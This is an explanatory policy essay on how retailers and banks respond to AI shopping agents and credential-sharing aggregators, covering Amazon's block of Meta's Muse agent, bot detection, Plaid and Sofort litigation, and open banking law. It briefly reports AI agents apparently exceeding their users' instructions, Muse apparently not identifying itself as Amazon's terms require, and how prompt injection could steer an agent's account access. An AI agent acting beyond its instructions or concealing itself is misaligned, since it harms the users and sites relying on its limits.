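Lawsuits take years, so platforms also try to keep agents out by technical means. The mildest is robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want and the pages they should leave alone. Operators choose whether their crawlers comply. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reports that Amazon used the file against two more OpenAI programs in November 2025. One of them, ChatGPT-User, fetches live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI's economists have estimated that such programs help answer about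 50 million shopping queries a day.

Amazon's change to its robots.txt file had no legal force, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* pointed out, so the bots could ignore it. The technical standard for robots.txt states that the rules are not access authorization. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, held that ignoring the file is not circumvention under the DMCA, and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The file was also designed for crawlers. A local agent works through an ordinary browser, which doesn't consult it.

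Bot detection goes further by estimating how likely it is that a program is controlling a visit. The shop's software looks at where the request comes from, how the browser is configured and how the visitor moves through the site. People can look like programs if they share an office network with hundreds of others, use privacy software that hides the usual details, or navigate by keyboard because they can't use a mouse. Even a good detector makes many mistakes on a busy site. If a shop gets a million human visits a day and wrongly blocks one in 200, it turns people away 5,000 times a day.

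Local agents worsen the trade-off between catching agents and wrongly flagging people. They share the customer's browser, device and cookies, so much of the evidence correctly points to a genuine customer. A shop that wants to catch more of these agents has to treat weaker signs as suspicious, so it will also flag more people who aren't using agents.

CAPTCHAs require visitors to prove they are human. They annoy visitors and shut out some people with impaired sight or hearing, and designers have less room to make them harder now that AI models read distorted pictures so well. They also don't reliably distinguish a customer from the customer's agent. When OpenAI's cloud agent met a CAPTCHA, Voorhees solved it by hand and the agent carried on. The test correctly confirmed that a person was present, but it didn't show who would be clicking afterwards.

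*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's advice to retailers, recommends bot detection and limits on how quickly an account can make transactions. Such limits are fairer than most blocks because they restrain an agent only when it behaves unlike any customer, so an agent can still buy a single item. They won't satisfy a shop that objects to agents making even that purchase.

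The harshest measure is to suspend the account. Amazon reserves the right to terminate accounts "in its sole discretion", and ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* reads this as covering customers who let a non-compliant agent in. Suspension works however the agent is designed and doesn't require a court case. But it punishes the customer, who may lose an order history, a paid membership and the easiest way to return things, while the developer loses one user's visits to one shop. The customer may not even have known that the agent would go there, for example if they asked it to find the cheapest toner on the web. A popup warning before suspension would be easy to provide and would avoid much of this unfairness.

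### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon used a popup against Muse, Meta's AI agent, in September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse launched on September 8 and runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which makes it a cloud agent. Each user's copy has its own browser there and keeps working after the user closes the app. The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026) reported that Muse bought tank tops from Amazon in a test.

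Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday, September 20. Its popup cites the Conditions of Use that customers accepted, but doesn't claim that Meta agreed to anything or mention hacking.

Amazon's complaint that Muse appears to store customers' credentials and the statement in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" can both be true, because Meta is describing what the model sees. Meta says the credentials a user shares, including passwords typed into the remote browser, go into secure storage on the user's virtual machine, where Muse can use them without reading them. The credentials are therefore still stored in Meta's cloud. Meta also announced a future version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which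 suggests that Meta could access the data in the launch version.

What matters to Amazon is that another company's computer can sign in to its customers' accounts. Hiding the password from the model stops a malicious page from tricking the model into revealing it, but the page could still misuse the signed-in session. To guard against that, Meta requires a separate program called Sentinel to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it buys anything. Meta can also pay with a one-time card number, though that protects the shopper less at a shop that already has the real card on file.

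Muse's apparent failure to identify itself is harder to defend. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves while browsing, and Amazon complained that Muse did not. According to Constantin, Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data, and Meta did not respond to three news organisations that asked about the block. Amazon could have blocked Muse more easily if the agent had identified itself, but Meta could then have argued that Amazon was shutting out an open and well-behaved agent.

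Amazon would have better facts in a lawsuit against Meta than it had against Perplexity. Meta's machines contact Amazon's directly, and Meta knows that Amazon objects. The popup would also help with a claim for inducing breach of contract, since any customer who continued past it would know about the promise, and so would Meta. Damage would remain the weak point in Amazon's case. Constantin notes that the two companies also do business with each other, which gives both a reason to negotiate.

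The block achieved in one evening what Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity had failed to achieve in ten months. Amazon filed its amended complaint in the lawsuit the day after the blocking began, and TechSpot reported the same week that Amazon was also working to shut out agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon's defences already affect customers who have never used an agent. The News International reports that Amazon has left product names and pictures out of its order confirmation emails since July, for fear that rival AI systems would harvest them from people's inboxes.

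## How did banks and data aggregators live with screen-scraping before open banking laws?

Long before Amazon blocked Muse, banks had to decide what to do about customers who let another company's computers log in to their accounts. These companies were data aggregators, which gather a customer's financial data from several banks for other services. Yodlee, founded in 1999, mostly supplied data to other companies' services, while Mint showed customers their data in its own budgeting app. Plaid came later and linked bank accounts to payment apps such as Venmo. For years the industry relied on screen-scraping, in which customers give the aggregator their bank password and its software logs in as them and reads the pages.

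### Logging in as the customer

Suppose the toner shopper wants an app that adds up household spending across two banks. With screen-scraping, it would work roughly like this:

1. The shopper picks a bank from the app's list and types in the username and password.
2. The aggregator's server submits them to the bank's login page, just as the shopper's browser would.
3. The bank's website returns the account pages, and a program written for that site copies out the balances and transactions.
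4. The aggregator puts both banks' data into one format and passes them to the app.
5. Its server keeps the password and logs in again whenever the app needs newer data.

Screen-scraping didn't require banks to build or agree to anything, so a small company could offer an app that worked with hundreds of them. *Banks, At Odds With Personal Finance Sites, Disrupt Service*, from the Associated Press (AP), described the result as an almost real-time view of a person's finances, which had been impossible a few years earlier. BillGuard monitored its 1.3 million users' accounts for fraud. Payment apps could immediately confirm that a user controlled a bank account, whereas previously they had to send the account a few cents and wait for the user to report the exact amount.

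But a password gave the aggregator far more power than any of these services needed. The spending app only has to read a list of transactions, while the password opens everything the shopper can reach online, which may include years of statements, a spouse's joint account and, at a bank that asks for no further code, the form for sending money. The password also keeps working after the shopper deletes the app. Changing it is the surest way to cut off one service, but that cuts off all the others too. On its *Data Aggregators* page, the bank PNC tells customers to change their password if they have forgotten which apps they linked, and then to reconnect the ones they still use.

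### Slow connections in 2015

Banks objected to screen-scraping almost from the start. In December 1999, the US bank First Union sued Secure Commerce Services, an online bill-payment company, for logging in with customers' passwords. The case ended without a ruling on whether the customers' permission made the logins lawful, and aggregators kept growing.

By 2015 Mint had 2.5 million daily users, and that autumn several of the largest US banks restricted its connections. Money's *Big Banks Are Attacking Personal Finance Apps Like Mint* reported that JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had briefly cut off aggregators that weren't their partners. Some Bank of America customers had similar trouble in October, according to Business Insider's *Big banks are firing out a warning shot to personal-finance startups* (2015).

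JPMorgan then took a milder approach with users of the desktop programs Quicken and QuickBooks. *J.P. Morgan May Unplug Some Customers' Access to Account Data* (Rudegeair, 2015) reported that the bank had written to a few hundred thousand of them in November 2015. They had until February 15, 2016, to sign in on the bank's website and follow some instructions, or the programs would stop receiving their data. This was a nuisance, but it let customers tell the bank directly that they wanted the connection, which the bank can't confirm when a third party simply logs in with a customer's password.

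The banks' main public explanation was server load. They told the AP that Mint's users were requesting data so often that the banks had to choose between serving aggregators and keeping their own websites running. The AP story gives no figures to support this, but it is plausible because scrapers log in whether or not customers open the app. An aggregator that refreshed a million accounts every four hours would log in six million times a day.

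The banks could have reduced this load by offering an API, which sends only the data an app needs. An opinion article in American Banker, *If banks fear screen scraping why are they fighting the alternative*, accused them of resisting APIs as well as scraping. It also reported their complaint that they couldn't distinguish an aggregator's repeated logins from an attempt to guess passwords. Both problems were probably real, but a bank that wouldn't offer an API was partly responsible for them.

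Security was the banks' other reason. An aggregator may hold one person's logins for five banks, so a thief who broke into it could do more damage than one who broke into a single bank. In 2015 this danger was still mostly hypothetical. The large breach that critics could cite was at Chase, which had reported a cyberattack affecting 83 million accounts the year before, according to Financial Advisor's *Why Banks Want You To Drop Mint, Other 'Aggregators'* (2015). The attack weakens the suggestion that data were secure as long as they stayed with the bank, though it doesn't show that aggregators were safe. The article also quoted the technology writer Bob Sullivan, who thought that scaring people away from aggregators could increase fraud, because the apps help them notice charges they didn't make.

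The banks also had a less public, competitive reason to object to scraping. According to Money, some of them had their own aggregation partners, which competed with Mint. Their security concerns could still be sincere, as with Amazon.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, made the banks' case in his April 2016 annual letter, *Dear Fellow Shareholders*. JPMorgan had read many of the contracts that aggregators and similar companies offered its customers. Dimon wrote that these companies took far more information than they needed, that many sold or traded it, and that they often kept collecting it every day for years, even from people who might have stopped using the service. He also warned that customers would bear the loss if a rogue employee at an aggregator used their passcode to steal from them.

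Dimon proposed that the bank "push" to each company only the information the customer had agreed to share, so that nobody would need to give away a passcode. This would address most of the complaints in the letter. It would also give JPMorgan control of a channel its competitors depended on.

### PNC and the account numbers

In 2019, four years after the first slowdowns, PNC changed its security system so that Plaid could no longer read customers' account and routing numbers, according to CyberScoop's *Venmo and PNC Bank are fighting over third-party data access*. The routing number identifies the bank, and a fraudster with both numbers can try to take money from the account. Karen Larrimer, PNC's head of retail banking, said that many aggregators stored account numbers indefinitely, often without the customer's knowledge.

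This complaint was more precise than those of 2015, but it fitted the case less well than it seemed to. Venmo needs those numbers to move money, so they were not surplus data. Finextra's *PNC Bank customers locked out of Venmo by data access dispute* (2019) reported that customers could still link their accounts by typing the numbers into Venmo by hand. The block therefore removed Plaid as an intermediary but left the numbers with Venmo. PNC also suggested that a customer who complained try Zelle, a Venmo competitor that PNC co-owned with other banks.

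Venmo urged its users to pressure PNC and supplied the wording for a complaint, which people posted hundreds of times. WHYY's *PNC customers frustrated over restricted access to third party payment apps* described one customer who reconnected with advice from Venmo, not the bank. Another customer, Chad Thornburg of Perry, Michigan, closed his PNC account.

PNC's advice page describes a better control. When a customer links an account to a financial app, PNC asks for a one-time passcode and sends an alert to confirm that the customer started the process. This lets customers connect the apps they want and warns them about connections they didn't start.

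### What Plaid's users thought they had agreed to

In the largest US case about bank passwords, consumers sued the data aggregator Plaid. Eleven people filed five lawsuits between May and July 2020, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California combined them. Its *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations.

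From about 2016, they said, Plaid showed Venmo users a login screen with their own bank's logo and colours, so users believed they were giving their password to the bank. An earlier screen carried a promise that Venmo would never have access to their credentials, which could be true even though the credentials went to Plaid. The screen named Plaid but didn't explain what Plaid was, and the sentence about its privacy policy was in the smallest type on the page.

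The plaintiffs alleged that Plaid then collected all the data it could reach, including an average of 3,700 transactions per person, refreshed every few hours, and information about joint account holders and children's accounts. Checking that somebody owns a bank account requires almost none of this data. Plaid denied the allegations, and the case never went to trial.

Plaid argued that the plaintiffs had wanted their apps to have the data and could have linked their accounts without Plaid. In April 2021, Judge Donna Ryu ruled that it was too early to decide the question of consent, and let the privacy claims continue along with a claim under California's anti-phishing law. The CFAA claim failed because, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge approves settlement ordering Plaid to pay $58 million*, the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Plaid's actions caused them damage or cost them money.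 Anti-hacking law was a poor fit for their privacy complaint, as it was for Ryanair's complaint about ticket sales.

The two sides agreed in August 2021 to settle for $58 million, and Ryu gave final approval the following July. About 98 million people were eligible, and Courthouse News reported payments of around $13.50 each. After $11 million in lawyers' fees, the fund could have paid that amount to about 3.5 million people at most. Plaid also agreed to delete some of the transaction data it held, collect less in future and explain itself more clearly when people linked an account.

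The case also provides some of the better evidence about customers' losses. Ryu rejected objections to the small payments, reasoning that no class member had out-of-pocket expenses from Plaid's practices, and the complaint did not allege any unauthorized transfers. The plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to look for one, because a financial loss might have saved some of the claims they lost. If Plaid's collection of passwords had led to widespread theft, they would probably have found a victim. But people who lose money from a bank account seldom know how the thief got the password, so the case doesn't rule out smaller losses.

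### Sofort and the German banks

German authorities had to consider whether banks may forbid their customers to share login codes at all, a question the US disputes had left open. It arose over Sofortüberweisung ("instant transfer"), usually called Sofort, a payment service that started around 2005. At an online shop's checkout, the customer gave Sofort the PIN for their bank account and a TAN, a one-time code that approves a transaction. Sofort's software then logged in to the bank and submitted a transfer to pay the shop. Unlike the US aggregators, Sofort used the customer's account to make payments.

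German banks launched a competing service, giropay, at about the same time. *The Federal Court of Justice-defeat of the German Banking Associations*, an article on the trade blog Payment & Banking that is very critical of the banks, reports that Sofort overtook giropay, even though giropay offered shops and their customers better protection.

The banks' terms required customers to keep their PINs and TANs secret and not to enter them with payment services outside the banking industry. Banking associations drew up the disputed version of these terms in 2009, and all the banks active in Germany used it. In 2010 giropay sued Sofort's operator in Cologne, according to the banking magazine bank und markt (2016). giropay complained that Sofort encouraged customers to break their banks' terms. A US shop might bring a similar claim, for inducing breach of contract, against an AI agent's developer.

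Sofort's side responded by challenging the terms. In March 2011 it announced in PR Newswire's *Court Action* (2011) that the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, had given the Cologne court a preliminary opinion that the terms were void insofar as they shut independent payment services out of the market.

The office reached its formal decision five years later, on July 5, 2016. The Bundeskartellamt's announcement, *Restriction of online payment services by German banking industry* (2016), explains that the clause broke German and European competition law because it impeded services that gave shops and customers a cheaper way to pay. The office accepted that banks had a legitimate interest in security, but held that the clause was not a necessary part of a "consistent security concept".

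Payment & Banking describes the banks as inconsistent, because their own apps invited customers to enter their login details for other banks. A bank that asks for a competitor's PIN can't easily argue that customers must never give a PIN to a third party. The banks could fairly have replied that they were regulated and Sofort was not, but that supports regulating Sofort more than it supports excluding it.

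The decision had little immediate effect because the office only declared the clause illegal and, at the parties' request, suspended enforcement. The banking associations appealed, and on January 30, 2019, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf upheld the finding. That day the associations repeated their security argument in *Entscheidung des OLG Düsseldorf zur Empfehlung von Sicherheitsklauseln der Kreditwirtschaft beim Online-Banking* (2019), a statement by BdB, BVR and DSGV. They called PINs and TANs the keys to a customer's account and said anyone else who obtained them might use them to read data or move money. They then appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and lost there too.

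By then the ruling had little effect on customers, because the banks had already changed the clause in January 2018, when Germany adopted EU legislation that put services like Sofort under supervision.

Giving Sofort a PIN was risky, even though the banks lost. Even Payment & Banking, which plainly welcomed the result, wrote that Sofort had read significantly more account data than a payment required. The banks were right about that danger, but it did not justify the clause they used to address it.

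A developer would probably find this precedent harder to use against a single shop, because the German banks had agreed on the clause together. A customer who wanted to use Sofort couldn't move to a bank with friendlier terms. Competition law is usually much stricter about rules that competitors adopt jointly than about one company's decision. Amazon wrote its ban on unapproved agents by itself, so a challenger would probably have to show that Amazon dominates a market and is abusing that position. If a trade association drafted an anti-agent clause and every large retailer adopted it, the German case would be a much closer precedent.

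### Tokens and private contracts

US banks and aggregators settled their disputes over screen-scraping mostly by contract. In January 2017 JPMorgan agreed to supply data through an API to Intuit, the owner of Mint, and it reached a similar agreement with Plaid in October 2018. Such an agreement binds only one bank and one company. It can specify which data the company gets, how often it may request them and who pays if something goes wrong.

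These connections replaced the password with a token, usually through a procedure called OAuth. The app sends the customer to the bank's own website to log in and approve the connection, so the app never sees the password. The bank then gives the app a token, a string of characters that the app includes with later requests.

| | Stored password | Token |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Whatever the customer can reach with it | What the bank has attached to it |
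| How to cut off one service | Change the password, which cuts off the others too | Cancel that service's token |
| What the bank can tell | Someone has the right password | Which company is asking, and for which customer |
| Whose cooperation it needs | The customer's | The customer's and the bank's |

As the last row shows, aggregators that moved from passwords to tokens gave up access that needed only the customer's agreement. A bank can refuse to issue a token, leave out data that would help a competitor or set conditions that a small company can't meet.

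Separate agreements could also have left every pair of companies with its own technical format. In 2018 banks, aggregators and financial apps set up the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit body that publishes a common API standard. An app built to the standard can read an account balance from different banks in the same way. But the standard is voluntary and does not oblige a bank to share data with anyone.

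The move from screen-scraping to APIs took years. PNC had blocked Plaid in 2019, but *Reminder* (2023), a notice from the investment-research company Morningstar to clients of its own aggregation service, said PNC planned to disable screen-scraping on November 1, 2023. Morningstar was moving its PNC connections to an API run by Akoya, a data network that PNC and other banks partly own. Clients could use the API only if they had signed an extra agreement about access to banks' data, so the contracts covered the businesses the aggregator served as well as the aggregator itself.

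### How an aggregator differs from a computer-use agent

An aggregator that stores passwords is similar to a cloud agent such as Muse. In both cases, a company's servers log in to somebody else's website with a customer's credentials, and the website's owner may not have agreed to this. A local agent needs only a signed-in session, not the password.

The biggest difference is that aggregators mostly read data, while computer-use agents also act. An aggregator that copies too much can seriously harm someone's privacy, but it doesn't change their bank balance. An agent that misunderstands the toner order spends the shopper's money and may send the parcel to the wrong address. Sofort also acted, but only to make one payment for a purchase the customer had just chosen, using a code the customer had supplied for that payment. The toner agent may have to choose the product, seller and delivery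 option before it can pay.

Unused access is also more dangerous when an AI agent has it. A conventional scraper ran a program written for a particular bank's pages. Its password might have been enough to send money, but text on the page couldn't make the program do so; someone had to steal or misuse the password. A computer-use agent chooses each click after reading the page, so a prompt injection could make it use its access in ways its user never intended.

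The power the agent needs is also harder to define. A bank can list the data an aggregator needs, such as the balance and the last 90 days of transactions in one account, and attach that list to a token. A shop could similarly limit an agent to one purchase of up to $60, but it would have more trouble writing a rule that allows only the cartridge the shopper would have chosen.

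## What did open banking laws change, and would the same remedy suit AI agents?

The European Union settled its dispute over shared bank passwords with its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018 and makes the bank's consent unnecessary. Customers may use a licensed outside company to read their payment accounts or start payments from them, and the bank can't require that company to sign a contract first. The bank may turn a company away if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorized access, but it must report the refusal to its regulator. A similar law for shops would let the toner shopper's agent in without the retailer's consent.

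### From a shared password to a licensed visitor

PSD2 covers companies that read accounts, as a household spending app does, and companies that start payments, as Sofort did in Germany. The technical standards for both are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which took full effect in September 2019. For the spending app, they work roughly like this:

1. The company behind the app obtains a licence or registration from a national financial regulator and takes out liability insurance. If it misbehaves, the bank has a supervisor to complain to.
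2. The company's server identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate. The European Banking Authority, or EBA, explains that this has to be a "qualified" certificate, a type that EU law regulates. The bank no longer has to guess whether repeated logins come from an aggregator or a thief.
3. The bank checks the customer through strong customer authentication, which means two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. This usually happens on the bank's own website or app, so the spending app never handles the password.
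4. The bank sends the balances and transactions through a dedicated interface, an API for licensed companies. The spending app can't reach the form for sending money.
5. The app can come back for new data up to four times a day without the customer's involvement. After 180 days the customer has to authenticate again, so an app they have forgotten loses its access.

Payments generally need an approval code that works for only one amount and one payee. If a customer approves a €55 payment to a toner shop, the code can't be used to pay the shop €90 or to pay anyone else.

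A bank that has to build an interface for its competitors has a reason to build a poor one. The EU standards therefore require the dedicated interface to be as reliable as the bank's own website. The relevant chapter, *Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication*, allows the interface to be presumed down when five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. Licensed companies may then fall back on a supervised form of screen-scraping through the customer's ordinary login pages until the interface recovers. They still have to identify themselves and take only the data their service needs.

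The EBA has confirmed that a bank can also skip the dedicated interface and let licensed companies use the customer's pages all the time. A bank with a good interface can get an exemption from providing the fallback. *Article 33 Contingency measures for a dedicated interface*, as reproduced by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires at least three months of wide use and prompt repair of any problems, among other conditions. According to the EBA, regulators must revoke the exemption if the interface falls short for more than two weeks. The bank then has up to two months to provide the fallback, during which a payment company could lose a lot of customers.

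### Results in Britain and the EU

Britain went further than PSD2 required. In 2017 its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to pay for a common API standard and a body to run it. That body, Open Banking Limited, counted 31 million payments in March 2025, about 70 per cent more than a year earlier. By July it counted more than 15 million users, though someone with accounts at two banks can appear twice. The large banks' interfaces have lately been available more than 99 per cent of the time. That still allows up to about seven hours of downtime a month, which matters much more to someone paying at a checkout than to a budgeting app that can try again overnight.

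The EU set no single API standard, and its results were less even than Britain's. *PSD3 and PSR Published*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, lists inconsistent implementation between countries and uneven performance as two of the problems that new legislation is meant to fix. The difference suggests that Britain's common standard and central body helped, although Britain also had fewer banks to connect.

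The EU's new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will apply directly in every member state. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published* explains that banks will have to maintain a dedicated interface, with some exceptions, and give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw each company's access. National regulators will have to act "without delay" against poor interfaces, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*. Zammit and Savona, two lawyers in Malta, report that the European Banking Authority will write standards for performance, uptime and fallbacks.

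The EU's governments and parliament agreed on the reform in November 2025, and member states' ambassadors approved the text on April 22, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Finologee, a company that sells software to banks, expected the regulation to be officially published in the second half of 2026 and most of its rules to apply 21 months after it enters into force. On that timetable, the rules would apply in 2028, nearly nine years after the standards they are meant to improve began to apply.

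### The US rule that nobody enforces

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to their own financial data in electronic form. The statute's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Banks and financial apps still disagree about whether a company such as Plaid counts as such a representative, and the developer of an AI agent would face the same question.

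In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finished its rule putting section 1033 into effect. The rule required banks to share transactions, balances, upcoming bills and the details needed to start a payment for free, according to Digital Transactions' *The CFPB Releases Its Data Privacy Rule for Open Banking*. It covered only credit cards and everyday accounts such as checking accounts. The law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor notes in *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) that the rule left the payments themselves to other regulations. A European company can ask the bank to make a payment, but a US company would get the account details and have to use a separate payment system.

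Banking groups sued the day the CFPB finished the rule, and under the Trump administration the bureau stopped defending it. JPMorgan Chase then told aggregators in July 2025 that it would start charging them for data. Forbes estimated that the fees would cost Plaid about $300 million a year, roughly three quarters of its 2024 revenue.

JPMorgan argued that aggregators were overloading its systems. CNBC reported, citing an internal memo, that they had made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025 and that customers had initiated only 13 per cent of them. If those figures are right, they justify a limit or charge on background requests, but not a charge for data a customer has just asked to see. Europe's limit of four unprompted visits a day addresses the same problem without charging for customers' requests. By November 2025 JPMorgan had signed agreements covering more than 95 per cent of the aggregators'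 requests, at lower prices than it had first proposed.

The CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025 with a notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*. The agency sought views on who may represent a consumer, whether banks may charge for access to data, and data security and privacy. American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees* called this an about-face. In October a federal judge in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule during the reconsideration. Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* reports that the judge thought the banks would probably win. According to the National Law Review, one reason was that the ban on fees lacked clear support in the statute.

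On August 6, 2026, the CFPB sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review, normally one of the last steps before publication. Its contents weren't public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), but earlier reports suggested that banks would have to answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest. In Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026), experts predicted that either the banks or the financial apps would sue, depending on the fees. Bloom Credit (2026), a financial data company, described the proposal as still under review in October.

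The 2024 rule remains in the federal code. The injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can still enforce the rule. The rule's first deadline, for banks with more than $250 billion in assets, passed on April 1, 2026. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that many of those banks had already built interfaces because customers wanted them. In practice, US customers still depend on agreements between their bank and their app's data supplier.

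Congress is considering a bill that takes almost the opposite approach to Europe's. Under the House Financial Services Committee's *GUARD Financial Data Act* (2026), an aggregator would have to warn customers about the risks of password-based access and let them opt out. If a customer didn't opt out, the bank couldn't refuse to disclose the data. The bill would therefore protect screen-scraping from banks that want to end it. The American Bankers Association wants regulators to phase out screen-scraping and let banks block it, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

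### Is a shop enough like a bank?

In October 2026 large US banks moved to keep AI agents out of customer accounts (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*). Jamie Dimon said on October 13 that JPMorgan would not admit just any outside agent (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). The bank also blocked some services that let agents use customers' passwords to move money. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*). Lawyers expect lawsuits (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

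Section 1033 would do little to help these agents even if the CFPB could enforce its rule, because the rule covers data and the banks' main worry is agents that make payments. In Europe, a developer whose cloud agent starts payments from people's bank accounts would probably need a payment licence, which would let it claim access to those accounts. A local agent that clicks through the bank's website in the customer's own browser is harder to classify, since its developer could say it only supplies software.

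The open banking model faces further problems outside banking. PSD2 works partly because the law can list what a spending app needs. A shop could make a similar list for past orders, but to choose a cartridge an agent may have to read descriptions, reviews, delivery estimates and the manual for the shopper's printer. Some of what it sees belongs to other people, like the sister's saved address. This problem is much worse on social networks, where most of what a user sees is about somebody else. Facebook once let apps collect data about users' friends through an official API, although users could not consent on their friends' behalf. A personality quiz installed by about 270,000 people used the API to gather data on up to 87 million, and some of that data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

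Banks also had regulators long before open banking, with inspectors who could judge whether a refusal was reasonable. A toner shop has no such regulator. Consumer protection agencies can punish it for deceiving customers, but they don't oversee its computer systems or settle its disputes with software companies. Airlines are more like banks, since governments already regulate how they sell tickets, and travel agencies have used shared booking systems for decades. Open banking rules would therefore be easier to extend to air travel than to general shopping.

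A licence suits a company like Plaid, which serves millions of people and can pay for insurance and lawyers. But a programmer can rent a model and build a shopping agent alone, perhaps for a relative who can't see the screen. Requiring a licence would exclude that programmer, while a right of access without a licence would also admit careless and dishonest developers. Legislators could require a licence only from developers that hold other people's passwords or signed-in sessions on their servers. This rule would cover most cloud agents and exempt most local ones, which roughly matches how much harm a single break-in at the developer could do.

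Agents' tasks are also less uniform than banking tasks. Every bank can report a balance and send a payment. Shops have some standard functions too, such as tracking a parcel, returning an item or cancelling a subscription, and a common API could handle those. It would be less suited to the toner order, because the hard part is choosing the product.

PSD2's fallback may be the part that best fits computer-use agents, because they can already use pages made for people. A shop wouldn't need to build anything new. It would only have to let in an agent that identified itself, did what the customer could do and took no more data than the task required. Proving an agent's identity to thousands of shops is a separate technical problem. European banks could rely on certificates to identify companies only because few companies were licensed.

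Customers also have less need for such a right at most shops than at banks. Changing banks is a nuisance, and a bank may hold the only complete record of a customer's spending, whereas a shopper whose agent is blocked by one shop can usually buy from another. The need is greater with platforms that people can't easily replace, which is a reason to limit any duty to admit agents to the largest platforms.

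### A legal right to send an agent

Legislators and regulators in Europe and the United States have adopted or proposed rules that let customers give a third party access to their accounts. Some rules let the third party only view the account, while others also let it act on the customer's behalf.

| Law or bill | Whose systems it covers | May a third party read? | May it act? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
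| PSD2 | Payment accounts in the EU | Yes | Payments only | In force |
| CFPB rule of 2024 | US credit cards and everyday accounts | Yes | No | CFPB can't enforce it |
| GUARD Act | US financial institutions | Yes, even with a password | No | Bill in the House |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | UK industries that ministers choose | Yes | Yes | Needs regulations for each industry |
| ACCESS Act | The largest US communications platforms | Yes | Yes | Never passed |

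The ACCESS Act, which US senators introduced in 2019 and again in 2022, came closest to a general right to use an agent. It would have required communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users to build interfaces for third-party agents. A user could have appointed an agent to manage their posts, interactions and settings on the same terms as the user. Agents would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, so the bill also provided for some supervision. But it applied to social media and wouldn't have required Amazon to let agents use its shop.

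Britain's 2025 Act lets ministers extend the open banking model to other industries. It covers both data and actions, such as switching a customer to a cheaper tariff. Australia added actions to its data-sharing law in 2024. Both countries proceed one industry at a time, which lets a regulator work out the standard functions before anyone has a right to use them.

California has a much smaller right in force. Under its privacy law, consumers can appoint an authorized agent to tell a company to delete their data or stop selling it, and the company generally has to accept the request if the agent can show the consumer's permission. The law works because it covers only a few kinds of request and a mistaken one seldom does much harm. Legislators could fairly easily add subscription cancellations to those requests.

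Two New York bills from March 2026 would create a state version of section 1033. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they would cover all consumer financial products and small businesses' accounts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. They would broaden open banking but, like the federal rule, they concern data.

### Could competition law open the door?

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on a few very large companies, called gatekeepers, and it covers Amazon's marketplace. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users, and third parties they authorize, free and continuous access to data that the users provided or generated on the service. A European shopper could therefore let an agent read their Amazon order history to see which cartridge they last bought. The article does not give the agent a right to buy another one. The Act's duties to work with rivals'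 products apply mainly to operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings over how Google must share Android features with competing AI services, but such sharing would help agents operate phones more than it would help them buy from online shops.

Ordinary EU competition law might do more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for finding charging points work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing to make it work with an outside app can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform. The company may refuse if the app would endanger the platform's security or if the work is technically impossible. Otherwise it has to make the app work with the platform within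 a reasonable time, and may charge a fair price. A developer of shopping agents could argue that Amazon's marketplace is also a platform for others, since outside sellers use it. Amazon would reply that it opened the marketplace to sellers and never to other companies' shopping software. The developer would also have to prove that Amazon is dominant.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. Those chatbots had been using an official business API, so the case concerned a company withdrawing access it had previously granted. An agent that uses a customer's login to enter an online shop can't rely on any such earlier grant of access.

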